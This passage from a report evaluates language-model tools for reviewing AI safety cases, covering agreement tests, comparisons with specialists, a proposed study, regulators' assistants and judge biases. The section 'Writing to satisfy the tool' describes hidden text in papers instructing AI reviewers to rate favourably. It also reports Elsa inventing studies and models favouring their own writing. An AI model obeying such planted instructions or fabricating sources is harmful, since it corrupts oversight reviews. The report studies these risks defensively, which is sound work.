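Calderon and colleagues found a real example of this when they tested how well models rate summaries. People had given 89% of the summaries the top score for consistency. Mistral-7B passed on that quality because it also gave mostly top scores, although its ratings of the summaries overall correlated with people's at only 0.12. To correct for this, the researchers give more weight to items with rare labels. If the 20 flawed elements count as much in total as the 180 sound ones, Tool A's share falls to 50% and the tool fails.

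A newer version, *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), suits safety cases better in one respect, because it doesn't need the same people to judge every item. It draws three human judgements for each item, replaces one with the model's, and measures how much the agreement changes. It repeats this many times with different samples of items. By default, the model passes if the replacement increases disagreement by no more than 10%. For instance, if reviewers' chance-corrected agreement is 0.40, their disagreement is 0.60, so agreement may fall by at most 0.06, to 0.34.

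This test is meaningless when people hardly agree, because a model that answers at random can pass. In simulations, this happened only when human agreement was below 0.1, and Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only at 0.2 or above. Rohlinger and colleagues reported six kappas for reviewers of defeaters, and three were below 0.2, including both that measured agreement on whether a reason was good.

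Both tests measure whether a model fits in with the group, and neither can show that the group is right. In another simulation by Omar and colleagues, people belonged to two camps with different views, and a model that followed the larger camp usually passed. If a panel had five safety engineers and two chemists, a tool could probably pass while missing what only the chemists would notice. Calderon and colleagues also warn that a model can look good because the people it is compared with are weak.

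They suggest a variant for when only one senior person is available, in which the model and some less experienced people compete to match her. This would suit a field with so few senior reviewers, but it would show only that the tool matched her more closely than the juniors did.

#### Later incidents

Only outcomes can show that a reviewer or a tool was right, and safety cases produce very few. Suppose a tool approves 30 systems and none causes a serious incident. Even if each system had a 9.5% chance of causing one, that record would occur about one time in 20.

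Past accidents are an imperfect alternative, because the model may have read the answers during training. For example, a tester could ask a model to review the safety case of the Nimrod aircraft and see whether it finds the errors that the inquiry later found, but the inquiry's report has been public since 2009.

Smaller outcomes are more common, such as a developer correcting its safety case or withdrawing a claim. Similar outcomes have been used to test language models on scientific papers. In *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025), Guijin Son and colleagues collected 83 published papers with 91 errors serious enough to lead to a correction or retraction, then had language models look for them. The best model, OpenAI's o3, found 21.1% of the errors, and only 6.1% of the errors it reported were on the list. Its true precision may have been higher, since some of the others could have been real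 errors that nobody had noticed. Newer models would probably do better.

### How language-model judges compare with specialists

Nobody has applied these tests to reviews of AI safety cases, but researchers have compared language models with specialists in other fields. Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs*, recruited ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists, with an average of about 10 and 15 years' experience. In each field, the specialists read 25 questions a client might ask and chose the better of two answers, one from GPT-4o and one from GPT-3.5. GPT-4 then made the same choices:

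| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Specialists with one another | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with specialists | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as a specialist, with specialists | 68% | 64% |

Tossing a coin would give 50% agreement. In mental health, GPT-4's agreement with the specialists was closer to that than to the specialists' agreement with one another, and in dietetics it was only slightly closer to the specialists' level. Telling GPT-4 to act as a specialist raised its agreement by four percentage points in each field, which probably means one more question out of 25.

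The reasons they gave are more informative than the percentages. One psychologist called an answer harmful because it suggested a diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms, and a dietitian objected to a misleading statement about carbohydrates. GPT-4 often missed such problems and focused on whether the answer followed the instructions. It also tended to treat a more detailed answer as a clearer one, while the specialists often preferred a short answer that wouldn't overwhelm the client. A tool that reviewed safety cases this way might favor a long one over a shorter one with a sounder argument.

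Models do better when specialists have already written down what to look for. In *HealthBench*, OpenAI tested how well GPT-4.1 could judge whether medical answers met criteria written by doctors. It agreed with doctors more than the average doctor did in five of the seven areas tested. But GPT-4.1 only had to apply the criteria, while the models in Szymanski and colleagues' study had to work out what made an answer good.

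In law, the best models in *AIReg-Bench* came close to the experts' median, though only on short excerpts with planted breaches.

A study of scientific peer review comes closer to comparing lists of flaws. In *Can Large Language Models Provide Useful Feedback on Research Papers?*, Weixin Liang and colleagues (2024) measured how much GPT-4's comments on papers overlapped with those of human reviewers. For papers in *Nature* journals, the average overlap was 31% between GPT-4 and a reviewer and 29% between two reviewers. GPT-4 matched the reviewers by this measure, but only because the reviewers' own comments overlapped so little. A tool can therefore match one reviewer and still miss most of what a second would raise.

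Results also vary within a task. Calderon and colleagues tested models against experts' ratings of how well chatbots supported LGBTQ teenagers. GPT-4o passed overall, but no model passed on four of the ten qualities the experts rated. The models mostly failed on qualities that required emotional intelligence or an understanding of context. Similarly, a tool could pass overall because it is good at checking a safety case's form, so testers should report results for each step of the review separately.

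The newest models still fail many of these tests. Omar and colleagues tested 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra, on 20 sets of human judgements. Most of the tasks did not need specialists. With one standard prompt, the models passed in 71 of 201 model-task combinations (35%). Every model passed on the sentiment of restaurant reviews, but none passed on a set about loneliness, even though its human labellers agreed closely, at 0.90.

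Counting the best of up to five prompts for each model raised the pass rate to 47%. A developer that reported only its best prompt would make its tool look better in the same way, so testers should choose the prompt before seeing any results.

### How far a few cases can go

Omar and colleagues found that about 100 items were often enough for their test. One safety case can have several hundred elements, so it might seem that a single document would do. But elements of the same document have the same author, subject and style. If a tool misunderstands Larch, it will probably make related mistakes throughout the safety case. Statisticians allow for this by calculating an effective sample size:

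effective number of elements = total elements / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

Here m is the number of elements taken from each document, and r measures how alike the tool's results are within a document. With 25 elements from each of eight safety cases and r at 0.1, the 200 elements provide only as much information as about 59 independent ones. With r at 0.2, the equivalent is about 34.

Verdicts are even scarcer, because each document produces only one. If a tool matched the reviewers' verdict on all eight safety cases, its true rate of agreement could still be as low as 69%. If it matched 20 out of 20, the rate could still be as low as 86%.

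Few developers have published anything close to a safety case, and Yu and colleagues found no public expert reviews to compare with their models' reviews. A convincing test would therefore need safety cases that developers supply in confidence, or ones written for the study.

### A study for safety cases

The following design would be expensive but feasible.

#### The cases

Safety engineers and AI specialists write 12 safety cases of about 25 pages for fictional systems like Larch. They choose ten places in each case where a flaw could go, then produce two versions. Version 1 has flaws in five of these places and sound reasoning in the other five, and version 2 has the reverse. This gives 24 documents and 120 planted flaws, each with a repaired counterpart. At least half the flaws should concern whether the evidence supports the claim, and the writers can base them on problems that METR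 and others have found in real documents. Developers supply six real safety cases in confidence, which brings the total to 30 documents.

#### The reviewers

Three senior reviewers read each document independently and spend two days on it. With 18 reviewers, each reads five documents and nobody sees both versions of the same safety case. The 90 reviews take 180 working days, or about nine person-months, roughly twice as long as the outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case.

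Six people with less than a year's experience also review five documents each. If they find as many flaws as the senior reviewers, the study can't show that a tool works at a senior level, because finding those flaws doesn't require senior experience.

The tool's builders finalize the model and the prompt before it reads the 30 documents, each in a fresh session. Neither the tool nor the reviewers can question the developer, so the study doesn't test that part of a review.

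#### Scoring

Each reviewer and the tool list their objections in the same short form, name the three most serious, and decide whether to accept the safety case, accept it with conditions or reject it. Separate senior graders, who don't know where the objections came from, decide which ones match a planted flaw, which identify another real flaw and which are false alarms. Two graders judge each objection independently, and the organisers publish how often the two graders agreed.

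The organisers publish the pass marks before the study begins:

| Target | Measure | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Same flaws | Share of the 120 planted flaws found | Significantly better than 10 points below the average senior reviewer |
| Same flaws | Share of objections that the graders uphold | At least half |
| Same ranking | How many of the tool's three most serious flaws the reviewers also chose | At least as many as for a held-out senior reviewer |
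| Same verdict | Documents that all three reviewers reject | The tool accepts none of them |

The 10-point allowance is half the margin that Calderon and colleagues suggest for experts, and the study could barely support a smaller one. If the senior reviewers found 60% of the flaws, an equally good tool would pass on that measure only about 60% of the time. A tool five points better would pass about 90% of the time. Both estimates treat the flaws as independent, so the real chances are probably lower.

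The tool should also have to meet the first pass mark on the flaws that the graders consider fatal. There may be too few of these for a statistical test, but a tool that found 80% of minor flaws and 20% of fatal ones should not pass.

The verdict test can reveal a dangerous tool but can't prove that a tool is safe. If all three reviewers reject 12 of the documents and the tool accepts none of them, it might still accept about one in five such documents in the long run. A pass would therefore support the claim that the tool finds flaws about as well as a senior reviewer, but not the claim that it could replace her verdict.

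The organisers should also score a fake tool that flags nothing and another that makes the same ten generic objections to every document. If either passes, the scoring is flawed. A junior reviewer with a checklist is a stronger baseline, and Graydon and Lehman's criticism suggests including one. If that reviewer does as well as the tool, there is little reason to use the tool.

A pass would apply only to the model and prompt tested. When the builders switch to a newer model, they need to test it on flaws it hasn't seen, so the organisers might keep some of the 120 in reserve. But if they reserved 40 and the new model found 30, its true recall could be from about 60% to 86%, which is too wide a range to show whether it is better or worse than the old one.

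## What happens when reviewers work with such a tool?

The study just described would test a tool on its own. In practice, a reviewer reads the tool's output and decides how to act on it, and the two together can do better or worse than either alone. Graydon and Lehman point out that supervising a tool is a different task from writing or reviewing a safety argument, and that we don't know how well people do it. Even so, regulators in other fields have begun using such tools.

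### Regulators that already use language models

#### Elsa at the FDA

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether medicines and medical devices can go on sale, largely by reviewing what their makers submit. In June 2025, it gave its staff a language-model assistant called Elsa. According to *US Food and Drug Administration Shifts to AI-Enhanced Regulatory Review* (Athni, 2026), the first version helped staff summarise reports of side effects, compare drug labels, review plans for clinical trials and prioritise inspections. In May 2026, the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and began connecting it to a platform that combines more than 40 data systems. A reviewer assessing a new implant could then search old applications, trial results and reports of faults together.

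The FDA's published figures measure use and speed, not whether reviewers reached better decisions. The Decoder's *FDA bets on AI and cloud monitoring for clinical trials* reports that the share of staff who regularly use generative AI rose from about 1% in early 2025 to more than 80%, and that in early pilots some administrative tasks took 20 minutes instead of ten days. Several employees told CNN in 2025 that Elsa regularly invented studies and misrepresented research, and the agency's chief AI officer acknowledged that it could. The FDA has since upgraded Elsa several times and replaced its underlying model, so those complaints may be out of date.

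A reviewer can catch an invented study by looking it up, but she would have to read the original documents to notice that a summary had left out a real one. The FDA (2026) states that human experts verify all of Elsa's inputs, analysis and outputs, but such thorough checking would use up much of the time saved. Athni doubts that the agency will always have enough people for this, since the government dismissed about 3,500 FDA employees in April 2025 and later rehired only some.

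#### SimplifAI at the nuclear regulator

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) launched its own assistant, SimplifAI, in August 2025. FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026) reports that SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model and draws its answers from NRC documents rather than the web. The article also reports that most of the agency's AI projects were still pilots.

Nakanishi, in *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Power Uprate Reviews*, describes how the NRC is trying SimplifAI on applications to raise the power output of existing reactors. Such a review covers about 120 technical areas, and the agency wants to finish each one in under a year. Staff use the tool, or are testing it, for three kinds of work:

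- Checking completeness. Project managers use it to see whether an application covers everything it has to.
- Sorting. The tool puts each section of the application into one of three bins, following the NRC's guidance on graded reviews, and lists the criterion behind each choice.
- Comparing with the past. Technical reviewers are testing prompts that compare an application with earlier ones, and with questions the NRC has put to other applicants.

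The third use could reveal Larch's flaw if a reviewer had ever asked another developer about languages. Sorting is the riskiest use because it is a form of screening.

Nakanishi concludes from the trial that the tool works best with carefully selected documents and that a person must stay involved. He reports no measurements of accuracy or time. The NRC is losing the people best able to spot the tool's errors. In FedScoop's *NRC efficiency plan to reuse DOE, DOD data met with skepticism*, Commissioner Bradley Crowell says that 510 employees, many of them senior experts, left in 16 months, while the agency hired 59.

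### Trials in scientific peer review

#### Feedback on reviews

ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, ran a randomised trial of AI assistance for its 2025 meeting. *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) describes the tool, which commented on the reviews rather than on the papers. It flagged vague or unprofessional remarks, and questions that the paper already answered. Its designers kept it from suggesting new criticisms.

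The organisers randomly chose about half of the conference's 45,000 reviews to receive feedback. Reviewers got the feedback about an hour after submitting their reviews and could ignore it.

| | Chosen for feedback | Not chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews that the reviewer updated | 26.6% of those that received feedback | 9.4% |
| Average increase in length | 21 words | 7 words |
| Reviewers who changed a score before authors replied | 8.1% | 7.5% |
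| Papers accepted | 32.3% | 30.8% |

The first row slightly overstates the tool's effect. It leaves out 3,521 reviews that the organisers chose but that received no feedback, mostly because the tool found nothing to improve. If we count those, reviewers updated at least 22.4% of the chosen reviews, still more than twice the rate in the other group.

Two AI researchers then compared original and revised reviews without knowing which was which, and preferred the revision in 89 of 100 pairs. The pairs came from reviewers who had adopted more than 60% of the suggestions, so the figure doesn't describe everyone who received feedback.

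The difference in acceptance rates was not statistically significant, which is unsurprising because the tool mainly made comments more specific. If Larch's reviewer had written "the testing looks thin", the tool might have prompted her to say which tests were missing, and she could have added that the chemists tested only in English. But the tool would not have mentioned the tests if she hadn't noticed a problem with them herself.

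Verdicts may change more when reviewers use AI however they like. *The AI Review Lottery* (Russo Latona et al., 2024) estimated that AI had helped write at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. A paper near the acceptance threshold was 4.9 percentage points more likely to get in if it had an AI-assisted review. The study was not a randomised trial, and it relied on AI-detection software, which makes mistakes.

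#### A complete review from a model

For its 2026 meeting, the AAAI conference gave each of the 22,977 papers in full review a clearly labelled review written by a language model. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that the system wrote all the reviews in less than a day, for under $1 each. It checked each paper's argument, presentation, experiments, correctness and significance in separate stages, then criticised and revised its draft in a final stage. The AI reviews supplemented the usual human reviews and gave no scores or recommendations.

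Every paper got an AI review, so there was no control group for testing whether the reviews improved decisions. The evidence comes from a voluntary survey with 5,834 responses, roughly 2,000 of them about AI reviews. Respondents rated AI reviews above human ones on six of nine criteria, including finding technical errors and thoroughness. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to overemphasize minor issues and to contain technical errors.

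Among reviewers and the senior members who oversaw them, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found something a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed something a person would probably have caught. Only 13.8% said the AI review had changed their view of the paper. The true share could be higher, since Nisbett and Wilson found that people are often unaware of what has influenced them.

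Biswas and colleagues also had a language model plant 783 errors in published papers. The system caught 64% of them, while a single plain prompt to the same kind of model caught 43%. The system did best on errors of correctness (76%) and worst on errors about a paper's significance (45%). The stage that checked significance had caught 53% of the significance errors, so the system lost some of them when it compiled its final review. A reviewer who reads only a tool's summary may therefore miss problems that the tool found earlier. The test did not measure false alarms, and another model judged whether each review had caught the error.

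### Accepting a wrong answer

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's answer when it is wrong. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to grade breast X-rays for signs of cancer and showed them suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had deliberately made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

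| Radiologists' experience | Correct grades when the suggestion was right | Correct grades when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| A great deal | 82.3% | 45.5% |

More experienced radiologists did better, but even the most experienced group graded more than half of the X-rays incorrectly when the suggestion was wrong. All the radiologists saw a suggestion with every X-ray, so we can't tell exactly how well they would have done without one.

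A tool that lists defeaters doesn't suggest a verdict, but it can still do harm if its list makes the reviewer less thorough. Suppose she finds 70% of the flaws in a safety case when she works alone, and a tool finds 60%. If she accepts the tool's correct objections and still finds 70% of the flaws it missed, together they find 88%:

0.60 + 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.88

If the tool's long list makes her less careful and she finds only 20% of the flaws it missed, she and the tool together find 68% of the flaws, slightly fewer than she would have found alone. She needs to find at least 25% of the flaws the tool missed to do as well as she would without it.

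In his own experiments with defeaters, Bloomfield found that using the models was "somewhat addictive" and could take the place of thinking. In one trial, the models listed the general class of problem he considered most important but not the specific defeater.

#### Reading first

An obvious remedy is for the reviewer to record her own objections before she sees the tool's, much as the six reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case wrote down their doubts separately. Riccardo Fogliato and colleagues (2022) tested this order in *Who Goes First?*, with 19 veterinary radiologists who used an AI system to read X-rays. Those who had to give a provisional answer first were no slower. They were less likely to agree with the system whether it was right or wrong, so they relied on it less but not more selectively.

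This drawback may matter less for safety cases. A radiologist has to choose between her answer and the system's, while a reviewer can keep her own list of flaws and add the tool's good suggestions to it. ICLR's tool also gave feedback only after the reviewer had finished. The trial had no group that received feedback earlier, so it can't show whether the timing mattered.

#### Planted flaws

A supervisor could also add known flaws to some of the documents, without telling the reviewers which, and see which reviewers notice the flaws the tool misses. Airport scanners similarly add images of weapons to pictures of passengers' bags. One reason to do this is that people overlook things they rarely see. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in 100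 did.

If a tool catches most flaws, a reviewer will rarely find one that it missed, and she may stop looking. She would find flaws more often if some were planted. But Wolfe's experiment had participants search pictures, and it did not test whether planted flaws make people better at reviewing arguments.

### Biases in the model's judgement

Even a reviewer who checks every objection carefully can be misled if the tool scores documents on the wrong qualities. Language-model judges have well-documented biases toward longer text and their own writing.

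#### Length

In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Lianmin Zheng and colleagues (2023) padded 23 answers that contained lists by adding a reworded copy of each answer's own list. Two of the three models they tested preferred the padded version about 91% of the time, while GPT-4 did so about 9% of the time. Those models are now old, but the difference suggests that a builder should test each new model for a bias toward padding.

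Yann Dubois and colleagues (2024) tested a remedy in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*. In their benchmark, a judge compares a model's answers with a fixed set of answers. One model won 22.9% of the comparisons when told to be brief and 64.3% when told to be wordy. After a statistical correction for length, its win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%.

A correction like that is harder to justify for safety cases, because a longer document may contain more evidence. If Larch's maker added tests in 30 languages, the safety case would be longer and better. A tester could instead add ten pages of repetition to Larch's case and check whether the tool's judgement changes.

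#### The model's own writing

Arjun Panickssery, Samuel Bowman and Shi Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models score summaries of news articles. The models tended to score their own summaries higher than others that people considered equally good. When the researchers trained models to recognise their own writing better, the preference grew stronger.

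Companies already use models to write technical documents for regulators. In a demonstration for the US Department of Energy, a tool took about a day to turn existing safety documents into a 208-page chapter of a reactor licence application, which would normally take a team four to six weeks (Nuclear News, *The DOE’s plan for AI in NRC licensing*, 2026). An expert who read the chapter considered it about as good as a first draft. AI developers could easily do the same, but if Larch's maker used Larch both to write the safety case and to review it, the review might be too generous.

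The simplest remedy is to use a different company's model for the review. *Replacing Judges with Juries* (Pat Verga and colleagues, 2024) tested a version of this. A panel of three smaller models from different companies agreed with people better than GPT-4 alone did, favoured its members' own answers less and cost less than a seventh as much. The models judged fairly short answers, so the result may not hold for an argument of several hundred pages.

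### When every model misses the same thing

Using several models helps with favouritism, but it helps less with flaws that all of them overlook. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Elliot Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of hundreds of models. On one set of test questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but the most accurate models tended to make the same mistakes even when they came from different companies. The problem could therefore get worse as models improve.

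Bloomfield compared defeaters that ChatGPT and Gemini suggested for the same project. The lists shared many core concerns, such as whether the software tools were reliable. Each also had points of its own, so the second model was useful as a second opinion. He then tried to estimate how many defeaters there were in total:

estimated total = (defeaters on list 1 × defeaters on list 2) / defeaters on both lists

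Biologists use this method to estimate the number of fish in a lake, by tagging some and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Bloomfield's full lists, of about 40 defeaters, gave an estimate of about 70. He called the figure speculative, and it may be too low because the method assumes that the two models search independently. If they learned from similar text, they will find many of the same defeaters, which increases the overlap between the lists and lowers the estimate. Two identical models would produce identical lists, and the estimate would imply that they had found every defeater.

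A person's list is likely to overlap less with a model's, which is another reason for the reviewer to write hers first. But if she has learned what to look for from the model's reviews, her list may start to resemble the model's.

### Writing to satisfy the tool

A developer that knows which tool will review its safety case can write for that tool. It might do so honestly, by running the tool on a draft and correcting the flaws it finds. It could also reword the draft until the objections disappear, without changing the tests. Some respondents to the AAAI survey worried that authors would write for the AI reviewer in this way, but Biswas and colleagues did not measure whether any had.

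Rui Ye and colleagues (2024) tested two versions of the problem in *Are We There Yet?*, an experiment on language models that review scientific papers. In the subtler version, authors pointed out minor limitations of their own work. The models' criticisms matched those admitted limitations 4.5 times as closely as human reviewers' did. If Larch's maker devoted a page to the missing dates in its test records, a model might repeat that complaint and say little about languages. Developers should acknowledge weaknesses, so a regulator can't simply forbid this. A tester could remove the list of acknowledged weaknesses and see whether the tool still finds serious weaknesses.

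In the other version, the document contains text, which people may not see, telling the automated reviewer to be favourable. Ye and colleagues found that such text raised the models' ratings and made their reviews less like human reviews. In 2025, the newspaper Nikkei found such instructions in 17 research papers by authors from 14 institutions. One author defended the practice as a trap for reviewers who let AI do their work.

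A builder can reduce this risk by giving the model only the text that a human reader would see, and by treating attempts to instruct the reviewer as misconduct. Neither measure protects against visible passages whose wording happens to persuade a model.

A regulator could also keep some of its tests secret. It would publish its criteria, since developers are entitled to know the standard, but not its exact prompts, choice of model or spot-check questions. A developer could then improve its safety case against the published criteria but couldn't keep rewording it until the regulator's tool stopped flagging problems. None of the studies described here tested this approach. It would fail if the developer could guess the model, or if similar models shared the same weaknesses.

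### Losing the skill, or never learning it

All these remedies depend on people who can tell when a tool is wrong. Athni argues that FDA reviewers who rarely read the original evidence may lose that ability, and some respondents to the AAAI survey feared the same for scientists. Neither source measured this loss, but a colonoscopy study suggests it can happen.

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues studied experienced doctors at four Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help find growths in the bowel. They compared examinations done without the AI before and after the clinics introduced it. The doctors found at least one growth that could become cancer in 28.4% of patients before and 22.4% after. Because the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigned groups, changes in patients or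 workload might explain some of the drop.

Junior reviewers who work with such a tool may never acquire the skill themselves. In *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (2025), Hamsa Bastani and colleagues tested how AI affects learning among nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who could use an ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems correctly than those who had only their notes and textbooks, but did 17% worse than them in an exam without it. A second chatbot, which gave hints prepared with teachers instead of full answers, improved practice results even more and largely avoided the harm to exam results.

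The experiment suggests how to design a tool for trainees, although school mathematics is very different from safety engineering. The tool could prompt a junior reviewer to compare the users covered by the claim with those covered by the tests, instead of telling her that Larch's chemists tested only in English. She would then find the flaw herself and be more likely to look for a similar one next time.

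A log of disagreements could help train the reviewer too. Each time she rejected one of the tool's objections or found a flaw it had missed, she would record why, and a senior colleague would later check a sample of the entries. The tool's builders could also use the log to see where it needs work. The trials described here didn't test whether such logs improve anyone's judgement. The log would also omit any flaws that both the reviewer and the tool missed, so the senior colleague would sometimes have to review a whole safety case without seeing the findings of either.
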